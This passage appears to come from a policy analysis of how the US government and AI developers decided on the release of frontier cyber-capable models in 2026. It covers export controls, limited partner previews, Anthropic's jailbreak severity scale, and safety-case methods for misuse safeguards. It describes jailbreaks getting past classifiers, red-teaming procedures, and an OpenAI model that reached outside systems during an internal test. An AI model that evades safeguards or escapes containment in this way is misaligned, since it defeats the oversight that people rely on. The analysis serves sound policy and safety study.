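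No step in this sequence requires anyone to find that the safeguards are adequate. The order sets a capability threshold for choosing which models officials examine, but no standard for judging safeguards. The threshold cannot substitute for such a standard. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share a model, so a benchmark of that model would give both the same result, whatever safeguards surround it. The designation would identify both as deserving scrutiny, but it would not help an official decide whether a particular bank should have Mythos 5 or what the bank must do to keep it secure.

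The capability threshold is also narrower than Kratsios's argument requires. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside the definition.

### GPT-5.6 and the request for a limited preview

Officials were deciding such cases before they had a framework. In May, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 120 companies instead of 50, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By June, Anthropic was nevertheless adding about 150 organisations, so officials had either changed their minds or failed to stop it. The government told Anthropic that Fable 5 was the first test case for the new order, according to Fox Business's sources, and that test ended in export controls.

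OpenAI's release went more smoothly. The company showed officials its GPT-5.6 models and release plans in advance. At their request, it launched on 26 June with what OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners". A source told CNN that the White House made the request because of the model's advanced capabilities, in a story carried by Egypt Independent as *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). By 8 July the government had cleared the model for wider release.

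OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which sounds as if it only notified officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". McNeal (2026) repeats the remark in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, also describes the partners as approved by the government. Altman's version is probably closer to what happened, since he was explaining to his own staff why they could not sell the model more widely. OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, so outsiders cannot work out what the approved organisations had in common.

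The request does fit the informal bar that an official had described to Axios, Mythos's level of capability. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, appears to have been near that bar, since OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while producing about a third as much text.

It is harder to see a standard for safeguards in the result. During the preview, OpenAI kept running classifiers that could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation. The company had also run automated red-teaming, in which programs attack the safeguards to find weaknesses, for the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 AI chip. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete one by itself. Yet only about 20 organisations could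 use Sol on the day that Lutnick cleared more than 100 to use Mythos 5, which came with fewer safeguards and had usually produced a working Firefox exploit.

The browser tests differed, so their results can be compared only loosely. There could also be good reasons for the shorter list. Many of Anthropic's partners had used an earlier Mythos model for months, and OpenAI may have wanted to start small. But if officials were weighing capability against safeguards, there was a strong case for giving GPT-5.6 to at least as many users. Without a stated reason, outsiders can't tell whether officials applied a consistent test or negotiated two separate deals.

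A staged release has a practical advantage over a single yes-or-no decision because people can learn from the first stage. OpenAI said it wanted to see whether the safeguards restrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still finish their work. Twenty vetted partners can tell it a good deal about legitimate use but much less about misuse, because the government had chosen or accepted them as organisations unlikely to attempt it.

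OpenAI cooperated but wrote that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, because it keeps tools from defenders and others who need them. The company asked for a repeatable process for future releases.

### Who picks the partners, and what the August framework contains

In July, two people told CNBC that the White House was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic had previously made that choice through Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme, Daybreak. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) connects the change with Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse where government and industry would find and repair software flaws together. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies' access. The executive order had assigned the clearinghouse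 to coordinate scanning for flaws and distribution of repairs, not to approve access.

A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with June's licence requirement or with what Altman told his staff. It may be formally true, because OpenAI agreed to a request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which seems fair when the official making the request can resort to export controls.

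The stronger claim, that the White House had taken over partner selection entirely, rests on anonymous sources, and later evidence supports only part of it. Anthropic's October verification rules call for joint review of top-tier applicants, which is close to the joint selection in the executive order, but they describe no such government review for the lower tiers.

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies three days later. Because the White House has kept the document private, most published accounts of its contents describe what the order told officials to write. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) expected it to cover how developers find out whether a model qualifies, the security terms for government access and which trusted partners get models early. The article also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and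 Google commented on a draft. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, adds benchmarks and timelines. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, in which case it may mostly record existing practice. None of these accounts mentions a standard for safeguards.

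Three people familiar with the policy told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett that it would not apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026). Staff from the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive champions open models, attended the August briefing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

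The exemption makes some administrative sense. Nobody can choose trusted partners for a model that anyone can download, and an American voluntary scheme would not bind a Chinese developer. It is much harder to defend as a way of managing risk, because an open-weight model has no safeguards outside the weights, and nobody can withdraw it once people have copies. The exemption is safe only while open models remain well behind. Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote in August that open models did not yet match the top American ones, but CNBC had reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. That comparison concerned general performance, and Kimi K3 may be weaker at hacking. If the gap in hacking also closes, officials will be exempting models that have fewer safeguards than the ones they restrict.

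Little is public about how officials have used the framework since. Developers have released several frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but in mid-October Conner still listed as an open question which models the framework covers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a release whether the model was reviewed or whether it passed.

One later intervention did become public. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers until it had taken steps to secure US systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story. If a new model can find holes in American government networks, officials have good reason to fix them before even a close ally gets the model. But the UK AI Security Institute had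 found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards within hours, so the delay also held up some of the most useful evidence about whether safeguards work. A decision like this requires someone to weigh the risk from secret vulnerabilities against the benefit of better testing, which a simple rule would do badly.

### Can discretion be consistent?

The main objection is that, without a stated standard, officials cannot treat like cases alike and developers cannot know what to prepare for. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticised the government's willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly" cut off foreign use of the best American models. At the July hearing, the senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was making policy through private letters to individual companies,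 and said he wanted open rules that applied to everyone. A Republican member, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

The early cases allow a rough check.

| Case | Government action | Users allowed at that point | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | Opposed adding partners | About 50 companies | Security |
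| Fable 5, 12 June | Required an export licence | None, after Anthropic switched it off | Risk of diversion |
| Mythos 5, 26 June | Lifted the requirement for a list | More than 100 US organisations | "Appropriate safeguards" |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | Requested a limited preview | About 20 organisations | Advanced capabilities |

Officials seem to want any model near Mythos's level to go first to a small set of known users, and to the public only once officials are satisfied. By that rule, the outcomes are more consistent than Ball's criticism suggests. The methods vary much more, from a polite request to a letter backed by criminal penalties, and so do the sizes of the user lists. Developers building safeguards also need to know what satisfies officials, and the pattern doesn't show that.

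Consistency also depends on who is deciding. If the standard is mostly unwritten, some of it is lost when officials leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a changing group in June. Sacks had stepped back, his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, and the National Cyber Director's head of policy was going too. Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, disagreed over how far the Treasury should be involved.

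Some of those officials also have other dealings with the companies they judge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, and Axios reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has been open about his disdain for the company. There is no public evidence that this dispute affected the June decisions, but a stated standard would help officials show that it had not. Without one, they can offer only assurances. The testing has the same problem. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's testing body, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally reporting to a White House office. The tests are harder to treat as an independent check if the people supervising the testers want a particular answer.

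Sacks thinks the danger is in restricting American models at all. He responded to Kimi K3 by writing that "this is how you lose the AI race". A clearer standard would not satisfy him if it still kept models off the market.

Defenders of discretion make the serious reply that any fixed rule would be out of date within months. Kimi K3 appeared 38 days after Fable 5. A rule written in early June to restrict any model as capable as Fable 5 would have been restricting a nearly commonplace level of capability by late July, at least in general performance. Kratsios's warning about biology and nuclear threats also supports this argument, since a rule built around this year's risk may miss next year's. OpenAI, which wants a repeatable process, concedes that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used". Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates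 to more national security".

The reply works well against fixed numbers written into law but is much weaker against stated criteria. Officials could require that a partner's logins resist theft, that someone other than the partner can see misuse, and that testers have spent a set amount of effort trying to break the classifiers. They could raise the required effort as attacks improve without changing the criteria. Courts that decide case by case achieve some consistency by recording their reasons and following earlier decisions, and an agency could do the same even if it kept the records classified.

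The executive order already takes this approach to capability. It tells officials to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, so they can revise the tests and the threshold without a new order or law. The speed of AI progress is no reason they could not maintain a standard for safeguards in the same way. Kessler may partly agree, because he said at the same hearing that he expected the government to develop more rules for releasing frontier models.

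## The view that developers should judge, using a shared scale of severity

OpenAI asked for a repeatable process, and Anthropic proposed part of one, a shared scale for grading how serious a jailbreak is. On 30 June, the day Lutnick withdrew the controls, Anthropic wrote that the industry had no agreed way to describe this severity. Developers therefore had no common standard for which findings to fix first, and governments had none for when to act. Under the proposal, the developer would grade each jailbreak and respond in proportion, and officials would look at the grade instead of treating every bypass as a failure of the safeguards.

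Anthropic holds this view only partly. In the same post, it asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" and promised officials early access to test its safeguards. The dispute is over how much others should rely on the developer's own grading.

### Why the developer, and why a scale

Developers have evidence that outsiders lack. Anthropic's staff can read Fable 5's internal activations, review flagged conversations and run a suspicious request on the company's older models. They also have to repair the classifiers. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. After Amazon's report, it compared the results with other models and trained a new classifier in less than three weeks.

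Outsiders can find weaknesses in a model before its developer does, even when the developer knows the model well. Amazon's researchers found the bypass that led to the June controls, and UK AISI's testers found another within hours. The developer's knowledge is a better reason to let it grade the severity of jailbreaks than to rely on it to find them.

The case for a scale starts from the fact that no safeguard will stop every jailbreak. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a proof that no finite set of AI guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The intuition, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains, is that people can phrase the same request in endless ways, while a filter has a limited number of rules.

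The proof shows that a way past the safeguards exists, but an attacker still has to find it, which may be cheap or very expensive. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

If officials approved only models that could not be jailbroken, they would approve none. They need a way to decide which failures matter, and Anthropic proposes asking how much harm each one makes possible.

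### Four categories of use and the "safety margin"

A developer has to define what it was trying to block before it can say how bad a failure is. In early July Anthropic published a list for Fable 5 that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
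| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until it can better limit access to "known good actors" |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

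Anthropic sorted the requests by whether attackers or defenders gain more from the answer. The prohibited list includes some techniques that defenders regularly use, because those techniques help attackers much more. The high-risk category includes the everyday work of professional security testers.

Classifiers make mistakes near any boundary, so Anthropic set Fable 5's to block some requests that are probably harmless in order to let fewer dangerous ones through. Anthropic calls this the "safety margin", and it was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The Resilient Cyber article gives a first-hand example, in which the classifier intervened during a search for recent research on jailbreaks and Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5.

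The margin also matters when judging a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets past the classifier but unlocks only requests inside the margin or, sometimes, ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then were minor.

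That claim looks generous. UK AISI's testers had sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task, which seems closer to a narrow harmful jailbreak. In Amazon's report, the model also wrote code demonstrating an exploit, and Anthropic's own list puts exploit development in the high-risk category. Anthropic can reply that much weaker models wrote the same demonstration, but that concerns how much the attacker gained, and the category depends mainly on the type of task.

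For finding flaws, the two ideas merge. Anthropic wants to block "high-uplift" searches, meaning those that turn up flaws other widely available models cannot identify, and to allow the rest because defenders benefit from them. This rule is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because often nobody knows how obscure a flaw is until the model has found it. The boundary must also move whenever a competitor releases a better model.

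### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, which are CJS-0 (None, or "Informational"), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Graders score a jailbreak on four axes. Two measure what the attacker gains from it, and two measure how soon it could cause trouble in practice.

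| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works across many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

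Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies. If it produces twenty supposed exploits and only an expert could tell which two work, the score falls because the attacker still needs that expertise. Ease of weaponisation depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak could therefore provide expert-level hacking help but require an expert prompter to use it.

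The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, so wide publicity or ease of use can partly make up for a small capability gain.

The exception is a jailbreak with zero capability gain, which is rated CJS-0 without scoring the other three axes. Without this rule, a famous prompt that worked every time but produced only textbook material would collect points on those axes. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, a common way of slipping commands into a website's database, is CJS-0 because it comes from ordinary tutorials.

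Graders may raise the level set by the total if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it. A single output may be alarming enough by itself, for example if it reveals a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. The developer may have no quick way to fix the problem. Or the jailbreak may become much worse when combined with another one that has not been fixed.

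Suppose that in early December 2021 someone had jailbroken a model and used it to find Log4Shell, the flaw mentioned earlier, before anyone else knew of it. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it, so the capability gain would have been large. If the technique had worked only on that flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, which would have lowered the total. A grader could then have used discretion to raise the severity level, because Anthropic intends that discretion for critical, hard-to-find flaws in widely used software.

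If someone used the same jailbreak on a model today, the capability gain would be zero, so the grader would record CJS-0 without scoring the other three axes.

A severity score therefore needs a date. The score also depends on other companies' safeguards, because a jailbreak of Fable 5 gives attackers little if a rival sells an equally capable model that answers the same requests without one. This is reasonable for a single developer, since blocking what anyone can get elsewhere mostly annoys customers. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

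The bypass Amazon reported would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's account, but would score high on both capability gain and breadth on the officials' account. Graders using the scale could not have determined which account was right without tests on harder targets. A jailbreak tested only on easy flaws can wrongly score zero, and the draft does not make clear whether graders may use their discretion after a zero.

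### From severity to a response

Anthropic plans to use the grades to decide how quickly to act. For the worst class, it promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, so the bar for an immediate response is very high. It has also promised that a team will watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it invites researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

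The model for a shared severity scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave software makers, security teams and regulators a common language, but Resilient Cyber cites research finding that using CVSS severity alone to choose which flaws to fix worked no better than choosing at random. The scores did not reflect whether attackers were using a flaw or could reach the affected machine.

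The US government has changed its own practice for this reason. On 10 June, two days before Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, CISA issued new rules on how quickly civilian agencies must fix flaws. Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, reports that agencies now follow a decision tree that prioritizes flaws that attackers already exploit, can automate and can use to gain broad access. Anthropic's axes include some similar factors, such as ease of use, but not what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same jailbreak can do much less damage on a customer-service chatbot than on a model that controls a company's servers.

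The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Those criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes.

### What the companies' own frameworks require before release

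Developers need a severity scale mainly after they find a jailbreak. To decide whether to release a model, they use a separate document, usually called a safety framework, that names the capabilities that would trigger extra safeguards. All members of the Frontier Model Forum have published one that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting the capability thresholds and developing the safeguards can be hard.

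OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI may not deploy it until the risk of severe harm has been "sufficiently minimized". If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also do this during development, whether or not it plans a release. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends the level and type of safeguards.

OpenAI can argue in three ways that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient. It can show that users cannot get dangerous help even with jailbreaks, that monitoring would catch them before they did serious harm, or that only people it has reason to trust have access. A release to twenty vetted partners is still a deployment, so it has to meet the same test as a public launch. OpenAI can rely heavily on trust for the partners, but for the public it has to depend on robust safeguards and monitoring.

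The weak point in OpenAI's wording is "sufficiently". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reviewed the version introduced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It approved of the general direction on misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Of the four meanings of "adequate" set out earlier, OpenAI's wording is closest to a limit on residual risk, but the company has not put a number on that limit.

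OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that the company's model Astra was the first to reach the framework's Critical cyber threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, arranges the safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and blocking and monitoring once customers have it.

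Anthropic calls its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, a week after Fable 5 returned. The company supports its conclusions with long written arguments instead of a pass mark. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the section on misaligned models builds from numbered claims to an overall assessment of risk. According to an older summary of its safeguards, Anthropic had already given some users models whose output its classifiers did not restrict.

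Neither company appears to have linked its release decisions to the severity of known jailbreaks, though this would be easy to do. A developer could promise, for example, not to release a model to the public while any jailbreak graded CJS-2 or higher remained unfixed. Outsiders could check that promise far more easily than a claim to have minimised risk sufficiently, provided they trusted whoever did the grading.

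### Can companies grade themselves?

A developer that grades a jailbreak Critical may have to take its best product off sale, so it has an obvious reason to grade low. The scale's origins add to this concern. Anthropic outlined it on the day the export controls ended and published the detailed draft within days. In the previous weeks, Anthropic had argued that Amazon's bypass was harmless because other models could do the same. Under the zero rule, that argument alone is enough for the lowest grade. Its named partners in drafting the scale, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also sell AI models.

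Resilient Cyber compares this to software makers running their own system for scoring vulnerabilities, and would prefer that an independent standards group take over. The author discloses a stake in a rival scale from OWASP, a software security non-profit. That scale's founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA, so a wider group could still include the developers.

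Outside testers already complain about how developers handle their findings. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI and has better contacts at the companies than most researchers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he says that developers listen but dispute the severity, decide alone when to make repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would let both sides argue about severity in the same terms, but the developer would still make the final decision.

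The rule against lowering a grade would stop a sales department from negotiating a High down to a Medium after scoring. But it doesn't constrain the scoring, so a developer that wanted a low grade could choose weak comparison tasks and record a capability gain of zero.

There is also evidence that developers will accept large costs for safety. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic judged its own safeguards inadequate for its next models and gave up sales as a result. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about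 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

These decisions count in the developers' favour, but each has a limit. OpenAI acted after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test, so its earlier judgement about containing the model was wrong. Anthropic's pause covers only new models, and the company had put Fable 5.2 on general sale three weeks before Amodei's announcement. Anthropic can also decide for itself when the filters have improved enough.

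It is easier to hold back a product that customers don't have yet than to withdraw one they are paying for. The best public example of a decision about withdrawal is still the one from June, when Anthropic judged a jailbreak of its newest model to be minor and did not agree to take the model down. Uren thinks the company brushed the government off and should have agreed to reassess its safeguards. Anthropic's technical judgement may well have been right, but officials did not trust it, and a severity grade from the company would probably not have changed their minds.

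Others would therefore have someone else do the grading. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants a government process for assessing how severe new jailbreaks are. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and calls for a government-written scale of hazard levels for the models themselves, with required safeguards at each level, similar to the categories for nuclear facilities.

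### Partners who already have the relaxed model

The severity scale does little to help decide whether a trusted partner should get Mythos 5. It grades jailbreaks by what an attacker gains from getting past a safeguard, and these partners don't need a jailbreak because Anthropic has already relaxed the relevant safeguards for them.

The four axes do not cover the main dangers of release to partners, such as a stolen login or a disloyal employee. A developer could report that none of its models had an open jailbreak rated above CJS-0 and still have chosen its partners badly.

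Some of the ideas behind the scale can be applied to stolen accounts as well as clever prompts. To assess capability gain and breadth, an official deciding about an electricity company's access could ask how much a thief would gain from it compared with the tools already on the market, and over how many kinds of target. Discoverability would depend on how hard the account is to steal, which is determined by the company's security rather than the model. The official would also have to consider what the company has connected the model to, since an intruder who took over a model with access to live control systems might be able to do harm directly, without obtaining an exploit to use elsewhere.

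Jailbreaks still matter for the safeguards that stay on for partners. The biology and chemistry classifiers stay on for Mythos 5, and a jailbreak that bypassed them would be as serious at a partner bank as anywhere else. But the draft scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it can't be used to grade biology or chemistry ones.

The four categories of use are more helpful here than the severity scale. The upper verification tiers that Anthropic introduced in October permit work from the high-risk list, so a developer can use the categories to state precisely what a partner may do with the model. The developer also needs evidence about the organisations themselves to decide which of them should get that permission.

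## The view that independent testers should supply the evidence

Independent tests could have settled whether Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 also worked on hard targets. Without them, outsiders had to choose between Anthropic's account and the officials'. Supporters of independent testing want a technical body that sells no products and has no political superior to examine the safeguards before anyone decides. Whoever made the decision would have to address the body's findings.

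### Why the decider should not be the only source of facts

A developer can mislead without lying. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A developer has at least as much room to choose its words when it calls a jailbreak "minor".

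Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all the material behind its safety decisions, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows the material to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

Officials face different pressures. They have a reason to want proof that a flaw was serious if they have just forced the model off the market, and good news about its safeguards if they have promised it to a hundred companies. CAISI is exposed to both pressures because it is part of the Commerce Department and reports informally to a White House office.

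Independent testers would not decide how much risk to accept. UK AISI took this position early on, and techUK (2024), a British trade association, told its members that the institute did not intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe". Giving an electricity company Mythos 5 would speed up repairs but create a chance of leaks, and a government is better placed than testers to weigh the two. Testers can report how often an attack gets through. An official could still approve a partner after a bad result, but would have to explain why the benefits outweighed it.

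### How a safety case is built

Test results alone do not lead to a decision. If a red team breaks the classifiers after 40 hours, an official still needs to know whether 40 hours is a lot. A safety case is meant to fill this gap with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aerospace, nuclear and car companies wrote safety cases long before AI developers did, and Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, wants AI developers to borrow more of those industries' methods.

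*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two arguments a developer can make. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm. If it cannot argue that, it must argue that its safeguards keep people from using the dangerous capability. Given the Firefox results, Anthropic cannot make an inability case for Mythos 5 and exploit-writing, so its argument depends entirely on the safeguards.

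The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for building such an argument. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retesting, and judges whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The institute recommends that outsiders either produce the evidence or check the developer's, and that they also review the final justification. It also published a template of questions, which the abstract of *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* calls "lightweight". The principles do not cover security against theft of the model, so a full case needs a separate argument for that.

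Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through a detailed example in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Some of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, which presents the paper in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. Their imaginary developer sells an assistant to the public and wants to show that it does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a threshold, *T*. The developer has to set *T* as a number, perhaps of deaths or dollars a year, rather than use words such as "low risk".

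The developer then says who might cause the harm. In the example, it is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would need more than two weeks to have any chance of success. Limiting the case to this kind of person makes the rest of it manageable, but the developer must then show separately that the assistant adds no serious risk through anyone else.

The safeguards in the example are refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, bans and payments for reported jailbreaks. The developer also retrains the models every 24 hours against newly found attacks.

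To test the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that cover the route to the harm, and a red team tries to get the model to answer each one. The developer plots how many requests each tester has got through after a given number of hours. Constant bans would slow the testing down, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds time to their score. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks.

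The next step turns hours into harm. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from one success. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference is the uplift. Safeguards reduce it by costing attackers time. If an attacker needs four weeks with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards takes another ten, then only attackers who last fourteen weeks get the full benefit.

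Suppose that 20 people try each year. Without AI, each has a 1% chance of succeeding, which gives an expected 0.2 successes a year. An unprotected model raises each person's chance to 10%, or two successes a year. If only one attacker in ten has the patience to get past the safeguards, two people have a 10% chance and the other eighteen still have 1%, for a total of 0.38. The safeguards therefore cut the model's contribution from 1.8 successes a year to 0.18. The developer can multiply 0.18 by the damage from each success and compare the result with *T*.

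The developer also has to state in the safety case what would void it. Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep testing after release and, within a month of seeing that risk is heading above *T*, improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made every safeguard useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still had long projects to finish. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and warn that it would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause in days.

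Independence matters most in the testing step. The case assumes that the red team is more skilled than the attackers, has comparable resources and wants to succeed. Clymer and colleagues specify large payments for successful attacks and rule out other incentives, such as shares in the developer, which would exclude employees who own shares.

The result is much less certain than the formula makes it appear, because nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack next year. Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It may be most useful for showing where experts disagree. If two experts reach different answers because one expects 20 attempts and the other 2,000, they know what to argue about. Anthropic and the officials did not get as far as identifying such a difference in June.

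### A sketch for one trusted partner

That example suits Fable 5, where the public has to get past classifiers. Partners using Mythos 5 already have the cyber classifiers relaxed, so the time needed to evade them is close to zero and the case has to rest on other safeguards. For an imaginary electricity company with 25 users, it might look like this:

1. **Harm.** Someone uses the company's access to write an exploit that causes a blackout, at this company or elsewhere. The decider sets the highest acceptable yearly chance.
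2. **Users.** The 25 users are named engineers. The people to worry about are a thief with one of their logins and an engineer who sells what the model produces.
3. **Safeguards.** The company uses phishing-resistant logins, its own devices and background checks. Somebody outside the engineering team monitors use. The biology and chemistry classifiers stay on.
4. **Tests.** One outside team tries to steal a login. Another starts with a working login and sees how many exploits it can take away before anyone notices. An auditor checks that the company really made the background checks.
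5. **What gets through.** The testers estimate how often a theft would succeed and how much the thief could do before losing access.
6. **What voids the case.** The company connects the model to live control systems, stops keeping records or gives access to anyone else. A new model or a further relaxation of the classifiers also requires a new case.

The fifth step shows that quick detection is the safeguard that matters most. Suppose Anthropic has 100 partners like this one, each with a 2% yearly chance of losing a login to a capable attacker. It should then expect about two thefts a year. A thief whom the monitors stop within an hour may get nothing useful, but one who goes unnoticed for a month could get many exploits. The decider should therefore care more about the time to detection than about almost anything a jailbreak tester could measure. For the same reason, a partner with no stored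 record of its use would have a very weak case.

Having a month to correct problems doesn't help if a thief can do the damage in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle harms that happen this fast, which is the central question for partner releases. The case for release has to rest on preventing theft and detecting it immediately, because a later fix cannot take back an exploit.

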